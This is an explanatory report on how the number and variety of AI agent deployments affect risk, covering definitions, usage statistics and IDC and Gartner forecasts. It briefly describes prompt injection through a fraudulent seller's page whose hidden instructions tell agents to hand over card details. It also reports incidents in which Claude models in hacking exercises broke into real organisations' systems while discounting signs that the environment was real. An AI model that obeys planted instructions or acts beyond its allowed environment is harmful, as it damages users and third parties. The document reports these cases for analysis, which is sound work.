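# How the growing number and variety of AI agent deployments affects AI risk

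## What counts as an agent, a deployment and an environment

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or ordering goods. Agents spread quickly in the mid-2020s. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent products, 24 of which came out or gained major agent features in 2024 or 2025. Software developers adopted agents first, and companies now also try them in customer service, sales, finance and purchasing. Researchers disagree about how this spread affects the risk of serious harm, partly over facts and partly because terms are used loosely. Two people who both talk about "a million agents" may be counting different things.

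### A model that uses tools in a loop

A large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces only text on its own. If asked to arrange a purchase, it will list the steps, but the user has to carry them out, as Granados (2026) notes in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*. Tools let the model carry out the steps itself. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) gives a short definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal."

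Suppose a company sets up a purchasing agent for its 500 employees, and one of them asks for twelve monitors at under €300 each. The software around the model sends it the employee's request, along with the company's standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model outputs a request, in a fixed format, to run the catalogue search with "monitor" and the price limit as inputs. The software runs the search and returns the results to the model, which then outputs a request for the next step, such as checking stock or creating a shopping basket. The cycle repeats until the model writes a closing message to the employee instead of requesting another step. Each use of a tool is known as a tool call, and an order like this one might take twenty of them.

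Definitions of an agent vary. OpenAI's press material, quoted by Willison (2025), describes an agent as a system that can do work independently for a user, and doesn't mention tools. Staufer and colleagues are much stricter. They include a product in their index only if it can reliably make at least three tool calls without help, pursue broad goals, change things on a computer, and handle general-purpose tasks. A purchasing agent that only buys things would fail the last test, though the platform on which the company built it might pass. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses the broad definition, any AI system with tools that let it take actions, which is practical because tool calls leave records that researchers can count.

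Somebody has to connect the model to the catalogue, the budget system and the suppliers. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, identifies the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, as the predominant standard for this. MCP's developers liken it to a USB-C port, one kind of plug for many devices. It connects a host, the application that runs the model, to a server, a small program that offers tools. A supplier's server might offer a product search, a basket and a checkout. The host requests a list of the server's tools and receives a name, a description and the required inputs for each. When the model chooses a tool, the host sends the call to the server and returns the result to the model. If a call fails, the server can send back an explanation, such as that a date must be in the future, so that the model can correct the call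 and try again.

Permissions determine which calls go through. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the standard's specification, lets a server show different tools depending on the authority behind a request. A junior employee's sessions might get the search and basket tools, while a purchasing manager's sessions might also get the checkout tool. The specification advises that a person should always be able to refuse a tool call, but the protocol does not require any particular form of approval, so two companies can connect the same tools and supervise them very differently.

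A permission also differs from an instruction. An instruction never to spend more than €500 works only as long as the model follows it, while a payment tool that rejects larger sums enforces the limit whatever the model does. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends this kind of control for human approvals where possible, because a model may "forget" an instruction or an attacker may get around it.

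### One agent, 500 or several thousand

A deployment is an agent set up for real use by a particular person or organisation, with its own tools, permissions and instructions. *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or model and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, from the deployer, who uses the system under its own authority. Here the purchasing company is the deployer, and the providers are the firm that supplies the model and any software vendor that built a purchasing product on top of it. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for private purposes, but someone who sets up an agent to run a household's shopping has still deployed one in practice.

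Suppose each of the 500 employees starts six sessions a day, where a session is one stretch of work from a request to its completion. A manager who asks how many agents the company runs could fairly be told one, 500 or 3,000.

Counting deployments gives the answer 1. This count suits anyone who has to test the agent, repair it or answer for it, because the company wrote one set of instructions and a mistake in them reaches every employee. In an example from the documentation for Microsoft's system for managing agent identities, an organisation has one "Sales Assistant Agent", which five sales teams each deploy under a separate identity. An administrator can treat the five as one because they all come from the same template, and can block them all by disabling it. But each can also have its own permissions, which makes it harder to count them as one deployment, because test results for one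 may not hold for another.

The answer 500 counts the people the agent acts for. It measures adoption, and it also matters for access because the agent can work with each employee's mailbox, budget and level of authority. If employees could rewrite the instructions and add tools themselves, there would also be 500 deployments. Many personal assistants already let their users do this, which makes the distinction between a user and a deployer less clear.

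Counting instances gives 3,000 a day. An instance is one running copy of an agent, and in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) it corresponds to one user and one history of interaction, such as a single chat session. The paper compares instances to aircraft, where investigators need to identify a particular Boeing 747 as well as the type. If the company receives 4,000 unwanted office chairs, the auditor must find the session that ordered them, the person who started it, and any outsider who may have hijacked it. If a session lasts ten minutes and the working day eight hours, only about 60 of the day's 3,000 instances are running at a typical moment.

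The tool call is the smallest of these units, and there are 60,000 a day if each session makes twenty. Anthropic used it in its study of customers' agents because it had no reliable way to group separate requests into sessions. The company acknowledges that this gives agents that work in many small steps more weight in the sample, and that a single call does not show what a sequence of calls adds up to. Suppliers face the same limit. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project removed sessions from the version of MCP it released in July, and the protocol's architecture keeps the full conversation with the host. A supplier's server therefore receives a call without the conversation that led to it.

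Tool calls are still the closest of these units to exposure, which is the number of actions agents take where a failure could do harm, but counting every call can overstate it. If nineteen calls in a session look up prices and one places the order, the company's exposure to a bad purchase is closer to 3,000 actions a day than 60,000.

One can also count at broader levels, by product or by model family. If a vendor sells the same purchasing agent to 2,000 companies, that is one product and 2,000 deployments. Nearly all of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues studied depend on three model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The number of model families matters for correlated failures, in which deployments fail together because they share something, such as a model or tool.

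### How environments differ

An agent's environment is everything it can read or change while it works: files, websites, accounts, machines, people and other agents. A count of deployments doesn't show the large difference between 1,000 agents that do the same job in the same software and 1,000 agents that work in 1,000 different environments.

Environments differ most obviously in the tools and data an agent can use. Stein sorts tools into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the agent. A purchasing agent that can only search a catalogue can mislead an employee about prices, but it cannot spend money. IMDA also distinguishes tools by the systems they can reach. Some reach only a sandbox, a closed area from which nothing can affect other systems, while others reach the organisation's internal databases or outsiders'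 systems.

An environment's openness is separate from the power of any one tool in it. A constrained environment, such as a single supplier's ordering interface, allows only a few defined actions. A web browser gives an agent an unconstrained environment, where it can do almost anything a person could do online. This also exposes the agent to prompt injection, in which strangers plant instructions in text the agent reads to take control of it. The line between constrained and unconstrained is partly a matter of judgement. When Stein had six experts check an automatic sorting of tools into the two categories, they agreed with it 72% of the time.

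Agents that make identical tool calls may still differ in their stakes, as when one orders pens for an office and another orders medicines for a hospital. Stein estimates the stakes of a tool from a US survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's money and reputation. This is a rough proxy, because it scores the occupation and not the particular act. It also leaves out whether anyone can undo the action, which IMDA lists separately. A meeting is easy to move, but a signed contract or a completed sale is harder to undo because it creates obligations to someone else.

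In IMDA's scheme, supervision ranges from a person approving every action, to approving only important or critical steps, to only watching and perhaps checking the records afterwards. Anthropic treats autonomy, the degree to which an agent works without human direction, as a feature of a deployment rather than of a model, because the model, the user's habits and the design of the product all shape it. Supervision can also vary within a single deployment. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company in Singapore, scored each type of internal IT request by how severe a mistake would be, whether it could be reversed and how feasible human review was. Its agent now resolves about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a repair that an engineer must approve. It is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

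Finally, other agents may be acting in the same environment. The purchasing agent might deal with a supplier's sales agent, or take its stock figures from an agent in the warehouse. IMDA gives the example of a supply chain in which one invented inventory figure leads to orders at later steps that are far too large or too small. When agents from several companies interact, no single company can inspect the whole system, and testing it beforehand becomes harder.

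### The same instructions in two settings

The purchasing agent's instruction is "keep at least 200 boxes of printer paper in stock and buy from the cheapest seller". In one office, it can read the stock list and a catalogue of approved suppliers, and it drafts orders for a manager to sign. Someone mistypes the stock as 20 boxes instead of 200, so the agent drafts an order for 180 unneeded boxes, and the manager deletes it.

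In a second office, the same model with the same instruction has a web browser and a company payment card, and nobody reviews its orders, so the same typing error now costs money. The cheapest seller on an open marketplace may also be a fraud whose product page contains hidden instructions for agents to confirm the card details on another site. According to Stein, the underlying model determines an agent's tendency to misbehave, and the agent's tools determine whether that tendency turns into harmful actions.

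A different environment can turn an assigned task into an intrusion even when the instructions stay the same. In July 2026 Anthropic reported on exercises in which its Claude models had to break into a machine on a network and retrieve a hidden piece of text, a standard way to measure hacking skill. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests had left internet access available. In three incidents Claude got into the production systems of real organisations, and by September Anthropic had identified four such incidents. Breaking into the target would have been part of the exercise on a closed network, but on the open internet it was an intrusion into a real organisation. Anthropic also faulted the models for discounting evidence that their surroundings were real, though a closed network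 would have contained that error.

### What risk depends on

The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. For agents, it helps to split the probability into three components. The first is exposure, which for the purchasing agent is the number of orders it places with real money. The second is the failure rate, the share of those orders that go wrong. This rate depends on the environment, so an agent that errs once in 10,000 orders from a tidy catalogue may err far more often on the open web. The third is the chance that somebody catches the failure in time, such as a manager who reads the order or a supplier who calls to check that the buyer really wants 4,000 chairs. Severity is the amount of harm a failure does if nobody catches it in time.

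People hold four main views about how the spread of agents affects risk. Some think risk grows as agents take more actions in untested settings. Others think wide use makes agents safer, because it exposes failures that developers then fix. A third group thinks a small number of deployments carry most of the danger, and a fourth worries mainly about the links between agents, through which one failure can reach many. Much of the disagreement is about whether tests predict how agents behave in new settings, who can see what agents do, and whether anyone finds and counts the failures.

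## How widely agents are used today

Nobody has counted the world's agents or the actions they take. Researchers instead count things that leave records, such as tool downloads, tool calls that reach one company's models, survey answers, and weekly users of an agent product. The results differ on where agents work, largely because a busy coding agent adds far more to some of these counts than to others.

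### The tools developers install

The broadest count comes from Stein's study of MCP tools, which covers November 2024 to February 2026. Stein searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and Smithery, a directory of MCP servers, and found 73,338 possible servers. Stein then removed duplicates, entries that no user had starred, and entries that were documentation or unrelated code. This left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools in total.

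Stein estimated use from monthly downloads on NPM and PyPI, the two registries from which programmers usually install this kind of software. Only 3,854 of the servers had download figures. Between January 2025 and February 2026, the number of public tools grew 36-fold, and downloads rose from about 80,000 to 14 million a month.

Stein argues that five changes in tools expand what agents can do and increase the risks. Tools can move from reading to acting, from constrained to unconstrained environments, and from low stakes to high. They can also spread across more kinds of work and more countries, and AI can help write them.

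The clearest change is the growth of action tools, which went from 27% of downloads at the start of the period to 65% at the end. Among servers published by registered companies, such as PayPal and Google, their share rose from 21% to 71%. Tools for particular programs drove the early growth, and tools that control a browser or a whole computer drove the later growth.

The share of downloads that went to tools for unconstrained environments grew more slowly, from 41% to 50%. Of these downloads, 94% were of tools that also let the agent act, whereas 95% of downloaded perception tools worked in constrained environments, such as a single database. The share of published servers that give access to unconstrained environments stayed near 21%, so the growth came almost entirely from what people chose to install.

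Most action tools support occupations with medium stakes, such as administering computer systems. Finance is the main exception. The number of servers Stein found that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Some handle cryptocurrency, where a mistaken payment is harder to reverse. Stein also found tools for managing medication, filing taxes, steering drones and producing legal documents, but these tend to cover the lower-stakes parts of the job. Medical tools, for instance, process images rather than authorise prescriptions. Companies may well keep higher-stakes tools private, and a search of public code would miss those.

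The share of new servers that show signs of AI help in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Stein looked for traces such as an AI agent named as co-author of a change, or a settings file for a coding agent. This method misses unlabelled AI help, and it counts any server with a single trace, however little of it the AI wrote. Changes in labelling habits alone are unlikely to explain a tenfold rise. If agents can build tools for other agents, programmers' time no longer limits the supply of tools.

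### Why downloads are not actions

A download shows only that a computer fetched a copy of a server's code, not how much the server is used. The purchasing company in the earlier example could install its catalogue server once and then make 60,000 tool calls a day. A programmer whose testing system creates a new virtual machine for every run could download the same server hundreds of times a day and hardly use it. Registry counts also leave out copies that a company stores internally, servers that run on a supplier's own machines, and connections built into chat apps. Stein warns that the figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out rather than what companies routinely use.

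Another problem with the 65% is that it is better evidence of what people equip agents to do than of what agents do. NPM and PyPI count downloads of servers, so Stein treats each download as one use of every tool on the server. If a server has nine tools that edit files and one that reads them, each download adds nine uses of action tools and one of a perception tool, even if the agent never edits anything.

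Stein checked the download data's bias towards programmers against data from Smithery, which records some actual use, including use of servers that nobody has to download. Computing tools accounted for about 80% of use on Smithery, compared with 90% of registry downloads. Downloads therefore overstate coding's share somewhat, but coding makes up most of the activity in both datasets.

### What agents do with their tools

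Anthropic's February 2026 study measures agents' actions more directly. The company had a Claude model classify 998,481 randomly sampled tool calls from its public API, which other companies' software uses to access Claude. Nearly half were for software engineering. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and online retail each accounted for no more than a few percent.

Sampling by tool call overrepresents coding, possibly by a wide margin. If a coding session makes 100 tool calls, as the agent opens, edits and tests one file after another, and a customer service session makes four, then with equal numbers of each, about 96% of calls would come from coding. Similarly, if coding accounted for half of all calls, and coding sessions averaged five times as many calls as other sessions, coding would make up about 17% of sessions. Anthropic cannot correct for this without session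 records.

Only 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000 in a sample of a million, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The percentage does not show how many such calls happen in a day. Some of the riskiest-looking calls were probably not real. Anthropic cannot see whether an order to trade cryptocurrency went through, and it suspects that many apparent data thefts were security tests.

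A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls. Anthropic treats this as an upper bound because the classifier sometimes mistook human text for supervision, for example when an agent was moderating a user's message. When the classifier found no human involvement, it was nearly always right based on the data it had. That data did not include checks that customers carry out later in their own systems, so the upper bound is slightly uncertain. Involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones.

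Anthropic studied how long agents work alone by measuring turns in Claude Code, its coding agent, where it can follow whole sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

That near-doubling is easy to overstate because it concerns only a thousandth of the turns in a single product. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled in about a month. A faster model can finish the same job in less time and so look less autonomous on this measure. The rise was smooth across new model releases, so Anthropic thinks users' growing trust and ambition explain part of it.

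Experienced users supervise agents differently from new users. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share exceeded 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks they stop approving each action and instead watch, ready to step in. Some of the difference may exist because people who reach 750 sessions were more trusting from the start.

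How independently an agent works depends on the product as well as the user. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) compared Claude Code with a pool of ordinary chats and sessions in Cowork, its agent for office work. For blog posts and articles, the median conversation in the pool took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt. Claude also made more of the decisions in Claude Code when both groups used the same model, so the better models in Claude Code do not explain the whole gap.

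### How companies run agents in production

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examines what companies have built around their agents, which downloads and tool calls don't show. It surveyed 306 practitioners between July and October 2025 and interviewed 20 teams. Its main results cover the 86 survey responses about systems already in production or in a pilot with real users.

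These agents have limited autonomy. In 68% of cases, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 74% of the systems depend mainly on people to judge output quality. More than nine in ten serve people directly rather than other software, and just over half of the users are the company's own employees. Several teams told Pan and colleagues that they deliberately start with employees because mistakes inside the company do less harm and someone is there to notice them.

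Coding is much less prominent in this survey. Practitioners could choose more than one field for each system, and they placed 48% of the systems in technology, 44% in finance and banking and 42% in corporate services. Their answers covered 26 fields. One interviewed team had an agent that prepares requests for insurance approval on behalf of clinicians, and another had one that helps engineers sort through incidents. A survey like this counts each agent once, so a coding agent counts the same as an insurance agent even if it makes a thousand times as many tool calls.

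The sample is small and far from random. Pan and colleagues recruited through conferences on agents, online courses and their own professional networks, and most of the teams they interviewed were in the Americas. Companies that had abandoned an agent, or preferred not to discuss one, had little reason to take part. The survey closed in October 2025, so the ten-step figure is more than a year old and predates most of the growth described below.

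The ten-step figure comes from a broad set of business systems, so it is compatible with coding agents working alone for 45 minutes, a figure from the extreme end of one coding product. A programmer can run an agent's code to see whether it works, but an error in an insurance request may not be found until weeks later. It makes sense for companies to keep closer control of agents whose errors take longer to find.

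### Growth during 2026

The number of people using agents has grown fast since those studies. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), published in early June, put the weekly users of Codex, the company's coding agent, at more than 5 million. By late July, OpenAI was reporting 10 million weekly users of its agents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026). Chinese news sites relayed later figures of 20 million in August, in 虎嗅网's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026), and more than 35 million at the end of September, in IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026).

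The apparent sevenfold rise in four months partly reflects a change in what was counted. The June figure covers Codex alone, while the July and September figures add ChatGPT Work, an agent for general office tasks that OpenAI launched in July. OpenAI also built Codex into ChatGPT, as 虎嗅网 reported, which put the agent in front of ChatGPT's existing users. The figures count someone who tries an agent once in a week the same as someone who runs it all day. 35 million is about 3% of the 1.2 billion people who use ChatGPT each week.

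*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed picture of who these users are. OpenAI employees and paid academic contractors used the company's own data to study Codex use up to June, before ChatGPT Work appeared. Among people active on either ChatGPT or Codex in the previous 28 days, fewer than 1% of those with personal accounts had used Codex, compared with 17.3% of those with business accounts.

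Use is just as uneven within a single profession. Among engineers with business accounts, Codex produced 88.3% of the text generated by ChatGPT and Codex combined. Its share for the average engineer was only 26.8%, because a minority of heavy users raised the group's figure.

People are also giving agents longer tasks. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual Codex users gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person eight hours or more, and by May 2026 the share was 25.6%. An AI model estimated those hours from the wording of the requests, so the figures don't show whether Codex finished the tasks. During one week in June, about two-thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran more than one agent at a time. Among OpenAI staff, who have no usage limits and know the product unusually well, only 10.7% never ran more than one at a time, and 28.6% ran five or more at some point.

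A count of agent products also misses agents inside chatbots. Johnston and colleagues found that 60.3% of Codex turns used at least one outside tool, as did 21.9% of ChatGPT turns, through features such as web browsing and running code. Since ChatGPT has many more users, it could well account for more tool use than Codex. Most of ChatGPT's tool use is probably light, such as a quick web search, but it all counts under the broad definition of an agent.

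### Countries and devices

About half of the downloads in Stein's data came from the United States and roughly a fifth from Western Europe. China accounted for 5% of downloads of servers with action tools and 11% of downloads across all types of tool. These shares are based on the IP addresses of computers that downloaded from PyPI, whose users are mostly Western, so they probably understate use in China. Even complete data would show only where the code was downloaded, and the people an agent affects may live elsewhere.

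One plausible reason rich countries lead is that agents could do more of the work there. *The Delegation Divide* (2026) estimates that tasks an agent could take over make up 48.7% of employment in high-income countries and 31.0% in middle-income ones, where more people farm, make things by hand or do other physical work. Across 101 countries, this share has a correlation of 0.86 with actual AI use. Contrary to the paper's prediction, middle-income countries did not use AI less than their mix of jobs suggests. However, the usage data cover AI in general, and agents may not spread in the same way as chatbots.

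Browser agents do a broader range of work than the coding figures suggest. Stein converted usage data from several sources to the same US job categories, which allows a rough comparison.

| What the source counts | Period | Share in computing and mathematical jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads of public MCP tools | November 2024 to February 2026 | 92% |
| Public MCP tools published | November 2024 to February 2026 | 66% |
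| Use of Anthropic's API | November 2025 | 52% |
| Queries to Comet, Perplexity's browser agent | July to October 2025 | 30% |
| Workers worldwide | 2023 to 2024 | 2% |

The periods and units differ, so the ranking is more reliable than the sizes of the gaps. Johnston and colleagues describe an earlier study of Perplexity's users, which found that people used Comet for shopping, travel, media and job hunting as well as office work and study. Comet's users look more like the general public, perhaps because people can ask a browser agent to book a flight without writing code. Comet also works on the open web, which is an unconstrained environment.

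There is less evidence about agents on phones. Stein attributes the rise in action tools from registered companies partly to tools that control phones remotely, along with tools for browsers and desktop computers, but gives no separate figure for phone tools.

Agents that run on a company's own machines are harder to track because their activity doesn't appear in Anthropic's or OpenAI's logs. Three of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used models with openly available weights, which a company can run itself. One team had adapted such a model to maintain infrastructure and ran it on graphics processors the company already owned. Teams chose these models because of cost or because rules barred them from sharing sensitive data. The second reason suggests that some of the agents handling the most sensitive information are among those outsiders know least about.

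### Coding at the centre, other work at the edges

By every measure of volume, agents are used most for coding. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity more than doubled between late 2025 and mid-2026. But *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026) examined 25,264 code changes that agents had proposed to 2,361 open-source projects and found heavy use in only a small subset of the projects. Typically, a single developer both reviewed and modified the agent's proposed changes.

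The newer uses are small but growing faster. Knowledge workers outside software made up about 20% of Codex users in June, and OpenAI says their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers. They mostly asked for reports, spreadsheets, presentations and contracts. Developers have also built tools for many settings in which few people yet use agents. In Stein's data, tools for business, finance and customer service make up 18% of published tools but only about 5% of server downloads.

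One result suggests that the range of uses is not steadily widening. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) tracked the combined share of the ten most common tasks on each of its platforms between November 2025 and February 2026. That share fell in the Claude chat app, partly because coding work moved from there to the API. It stayed roughly flat on the API, where agents do more of their work. New uses may be appearing on the API, but they are not yet growing fast enough to outweigh the added coding work.

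When coding makes up most agent activity, the total can hide most of the change in where agents are used. For example, a thousand payments by agents in businesses that had never used agents before would barely change the total.

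## Forecasts of how far agents will spread

Most of the forecasts people quote about agents come from IDC and Gartner, which sell market research and advice to the makers and buyers of business software. Neither company publishes much about its methods. Their forecasts are still worth examining, because simple arithmetic shows what each would mean for exposure and where two of them disagree.

### A billion agents by 2029

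IDC's *Agent Adoption* (December 2025) forecasts more than 1 billion active agents worldwide by 2029, 40 times as many as in 2025. The number of agents would multiply by about 2.5 each year, doubling every nine months. Together they would take more than 217 billion actions a day by 2029, an average of about 217 per agent, or one every seven minutes.

IDC later gave the starting figure in an article for Chinese readers, which put the number of active agents in 2025 at about 28.6 million and forecast 2.2 billion for 2030. In July 2026, TMTPost's *IDC：2030年全球活跃Agent数量或将超过22亿个* repeated both figures and added a 2026 figure of 79.4 million. The 2026 figure is also a projection, so it doesn't show that the forecast is on track.

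The number of actions grows much faster than the number of agents in these forecasts. The Chinese article puts the number of tasks completed by agents at 44 billion in 2025 and 415 trillion in 2030. If these tasks are the same as the actions in the December forecast, as the growth rates suggest, the average agent performed about four actions a day in 2025 and would perform around 200 a day in 2029 and more than 500 in 2030. Between 2025 and 2029, the number of agents would rise 40-fold and the number of actions about 1,800-fold. Estimating exposure from the number of agents would therefore miss most of the growth in actions.

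It is less clear what IDC counts as one agent. It sorts agents into four types by how a company gets them:

- In-application agents come inside a product the company already uses, such as its customer database.
- Low-code and no-code agents are ones that employees put together themselves without programming.
- Standalone agents are separate products that work across several systems.
- Bespoke agents are built from scratch for one industry or one difficult job.

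It is still unclear whether an agent means a deployment, one user's copy or an instance, so the purchasing company in the earlier example could count as one agent or as 3,000. If each of OpenAI's 35 million weekly agent users counted as one agent, they would equal 44% of IDC's worldwide total for 2026. But IDC is counting agents in business use, so the two figures may barely overlap.

IDC's figure for computing is even harder to interpret. IDC expects agents to use 3.7 trillion "tokens/calls" a day in 2029, or 17 per action, but does not say which unit it means. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Seventeen tokens are about a dozen words, far too few for an agent that has to read its instructions and a list of tools before it acts. Seventeen calls to a model per action would be possible.

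### The older figure of 1.3 billion

A larger and more widely circulated forecast is 1.3 billion agents by 2028. ITPro's *Microsoft expects 1.3 billion AI agents to be in operation by 2028* reported it from Microsoft's 2025 Build conference as the company's own expectation. That November, Microsoft (2025) used the figure in launching Agent 365, a product for managing agents, and cited its source in a footnote as a May 2025 IDC "Info Snapshot" that Microsoft had sponsored.

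IDC's two forecasts are inconsistent. Steady growth between its figures for 2026 and 2030 would give roughly 420 million agents in 2028, about a third of the 1.3 billion it forecast earlier. IDC may have lowered its forecast, or it may have counted more kinds of software the first time. Lantern Studios' *What 1.3 billion AI Agents by 2028 Means for Business Leaders* (2025), a vendor's blog post, says the 1.3 billion includes chatbots and digital assistants, which would explain the gap, but it cites no source. The December forecast is the better one to use because it is newer and IDC has at least published the types of agent it covers.

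### Gartner's forecasts for companies and their software

In April 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that "an average global Fortune 500 enterprise" would have over 150,000 agents in use by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. News reports differ on which companies this means. *Gartner Predicts AI Agent Sprawl and Outlines Prevention Steps* (Mousicos, 2026) refers to the Fortune 100 in one sentence and the Fortune 500 in others. Gartner most likely means *Fortune* magazine's list of the world's 500 largest companies by revenue, not its better-known list of American companies.

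Across 500 companies, the forecast comes to 75 million agents, or an average of 150,000 each. The total is a little under a fifth of the 2028 total that IDC's figures imply. Companies of this size often have more than 100,000 employees, so the forecast amounts to roughly one agent per employee, which is high but not absurd if staff can make their own agents.

Gartner's starting figure of fewer than 15 agents per company in 2025 is harder to believe. It implies fewer than 7,500 agents across all 500 companies, while IDC estimates 28.6 million worldwide that year. ITPro reported that Microsoft's customers created over a million custom agents in a single quarter of that period. Gartner may have used a stricter definition for 2025, or left out agents that employees made and hardly used. In either case, much of the 10,000-fold increase could come from a difference in what was counted, so the forecast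 of 150,000 agents per company deserves more attention than the multiple.

In August 2025, Gartner (2025) made its other well-known forecast, which is due about now. It predicted that 40% of enterprise applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5%, and revised the announcement ten days later. Al Bawaba's *Gartner Predicts 40% of Enterprise Apps Will Feature Task-Specific AI Agents* (2025) reproduces the earlier version, in which agentic AI "will drive" about 30% of revenue from enterprise applications. Gartner changed this to a best case that "could" happen. The revised text also gives the forecast for the end of 2026 as "40%" in one place and "up to 40%" in another, and almost any result would satisfy the second wording.

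There seems to be no public count that would show whether the forecast has come true. In July 2026 the training company Enterprise DNA still listed it as a prediction, and had moved the 5% starting point from August 2025 to the beginning of 2026. IDC's comparable forecast, over 40% of enterprise applications, is for 2027. A count would need a strict definition of an agent. Gartner complains of "agentwashing", the practice of calling an assistant an agent when it depends on human input. With a loose definition, 40% is probably within reach already, since Gartner expected most enterprise applications to have an assistant by the end of 2025. Even a strict count would cover only what vendors ship, including any agents that customers never switch on.

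In its newest forecast, IDC expects the share of enterprises that run most of their business processes "AI-first" to rise from 13% in 2026 to 60% in 2029 (Gibson, 2026, *The five layers AI-first is rewriting*). An earlier report, *AI-first business processes will dominate by 2029* (Gibson, 2026), applies the 60% figure to the world's 2,000 largest companies and explains that it depends on companies leaving operations and decisions to agents.

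| Forecast | Start | End | Implied growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active agents worldwide (IDC) | 28.6 million in 2025 | 2.2 billion in 2030 | 2.4 times a year |
| Tasks agents complete per year (IDC) | 44 billion in 2025 | 415 trillion in 2030 | 6.2 times a year |
| Agents in an average global Fortune 500 company (Gartner) | Under 15 in 2025 | Over 150,000 in 2028 | Over 21 times a year |
| Enterprise applications with task-specific agents (Gartner) | Under 5% in August 2025 | 40% at the end of 2026 | Over 8 times in 16 months |
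| Enterprises that run most processes AI-first (Gibson) | 13% in 2026 | 60% in 2029 | 1.7 times a year |

### From office software to robots

Companies can add agents most easily to office software, because the documents, mailboxes and user accounts are already there. In-application agents are the most common type today, but IDC expects low-code agents to overtake them by 2030. An agent inside an application can usually do only what the application does, which keeps its environment fairly constrained. A low-code agent that an employee puts together may combine a mailbox, a shared drive and a supplier database in a way nobody has tested. Sales departments may be the first to have large numbers of agents, as Gartner (2026) expects agents to outnumber salespeople ten to one by 2028.

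Browser agents that work on the open web, such as Perplexity's Comet, are already on the market. IDC's four types don't separate them out, so its totals can't be used to estimate their number. Gartner estimates that a third of user experiences will move from ordinary applications to "agentic front ends" by 2028, which is the closest thing to a forecast for browser agents. Companies are also starting to rebuild parts of the web for agents. Futurum Group's *Microsoft Build 2026* describes Web IQ, a version of Microsoft's Bing search index that returns passages for an agent to read instead of a page of results. If many agents rely on one such index, an error or a planted instruction in it could reach all of them.

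BizTechReports' *Consumers in Asia/Pacific to Spend $32 billion on Programmatic Shopping* relays the main projection for phones, an IDC forecast that by 2028 consumers in the region, excluding Japan, will spend $32 billion through agents that run independently on their smartphones. Agents can already control phones through published tools, and a phone holds private messages, payment apps and the codes that confirm a bank login. The phone's owner has no IT department to set spending limits or review the agent's records.

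Desktop agents are moving from single programs to the whole machine. In June 2026 Microsoft announced Scout, which AI Signal's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026) describes as an always-on personal agent for work. Scout operates across Microsoft's email, chat and file storage and can also act on the user's own device. So far Microsoft has offered it only as an early experimental release, with controls for administrators. An always-on agent can act without a new request, which is one way the average could rise from four actions a day to hundreds.

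Microsoft built Scout on OpenClaw, a self-hosted agent that people install on their own computers. IDC says OpenClaw has long-term memory, runs in the background and contacts its user through messaging apps they already have. It spread around the world in early 2026, and China's national vulnerability database logged 82 security flaws in it between January and 9 March. IDC lists other dangers from how people set it up, such as leaving it open to the internet with weak login protection or storing passwords as plain text. A company can give Scout an identity and block it centrally, but nobody can do that for a copy of OpenClaw on a home computer. Forecasts of agents in business use also exclude private copies, so their totals may leave out some of the least supervised agents.

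The spread of agents into vehicles and robots is the least certain. In publicity for its November 2026 predictions event, IDC described AI as moving from the cloud onto devices, with agents at the edge of the network and robots already arriving. However, cars and robots don't clearly fit any of IDC's four types of agent. A driving system that turns camera images into steering is also a different kind of AI from the agents discussed here. A language-model agent would more plausibly enter a car through the voice assistant, where it could change the route or pay for a charging stop. An agent controlling a robot could affect physical objects and nearby people, and nobody could undo its mistakes by restoring an earlier version.

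### What could slow the spread

Many companies have seen little return on their AI spending so far. Moore (2026), in *Gartner report finds just 3% of organizations say they've hit productivity*, reports that only 3% of organizations say they have met their goals for productivity and savings. In a separate Gartner survey, 22% had scaled AI across several business units or adopted an AI-first approach. Gartner also expects agents to outnumber salespeople ten to one in 2028, but it expects fewer than 40% of salespeople to say agents have made them more productive.

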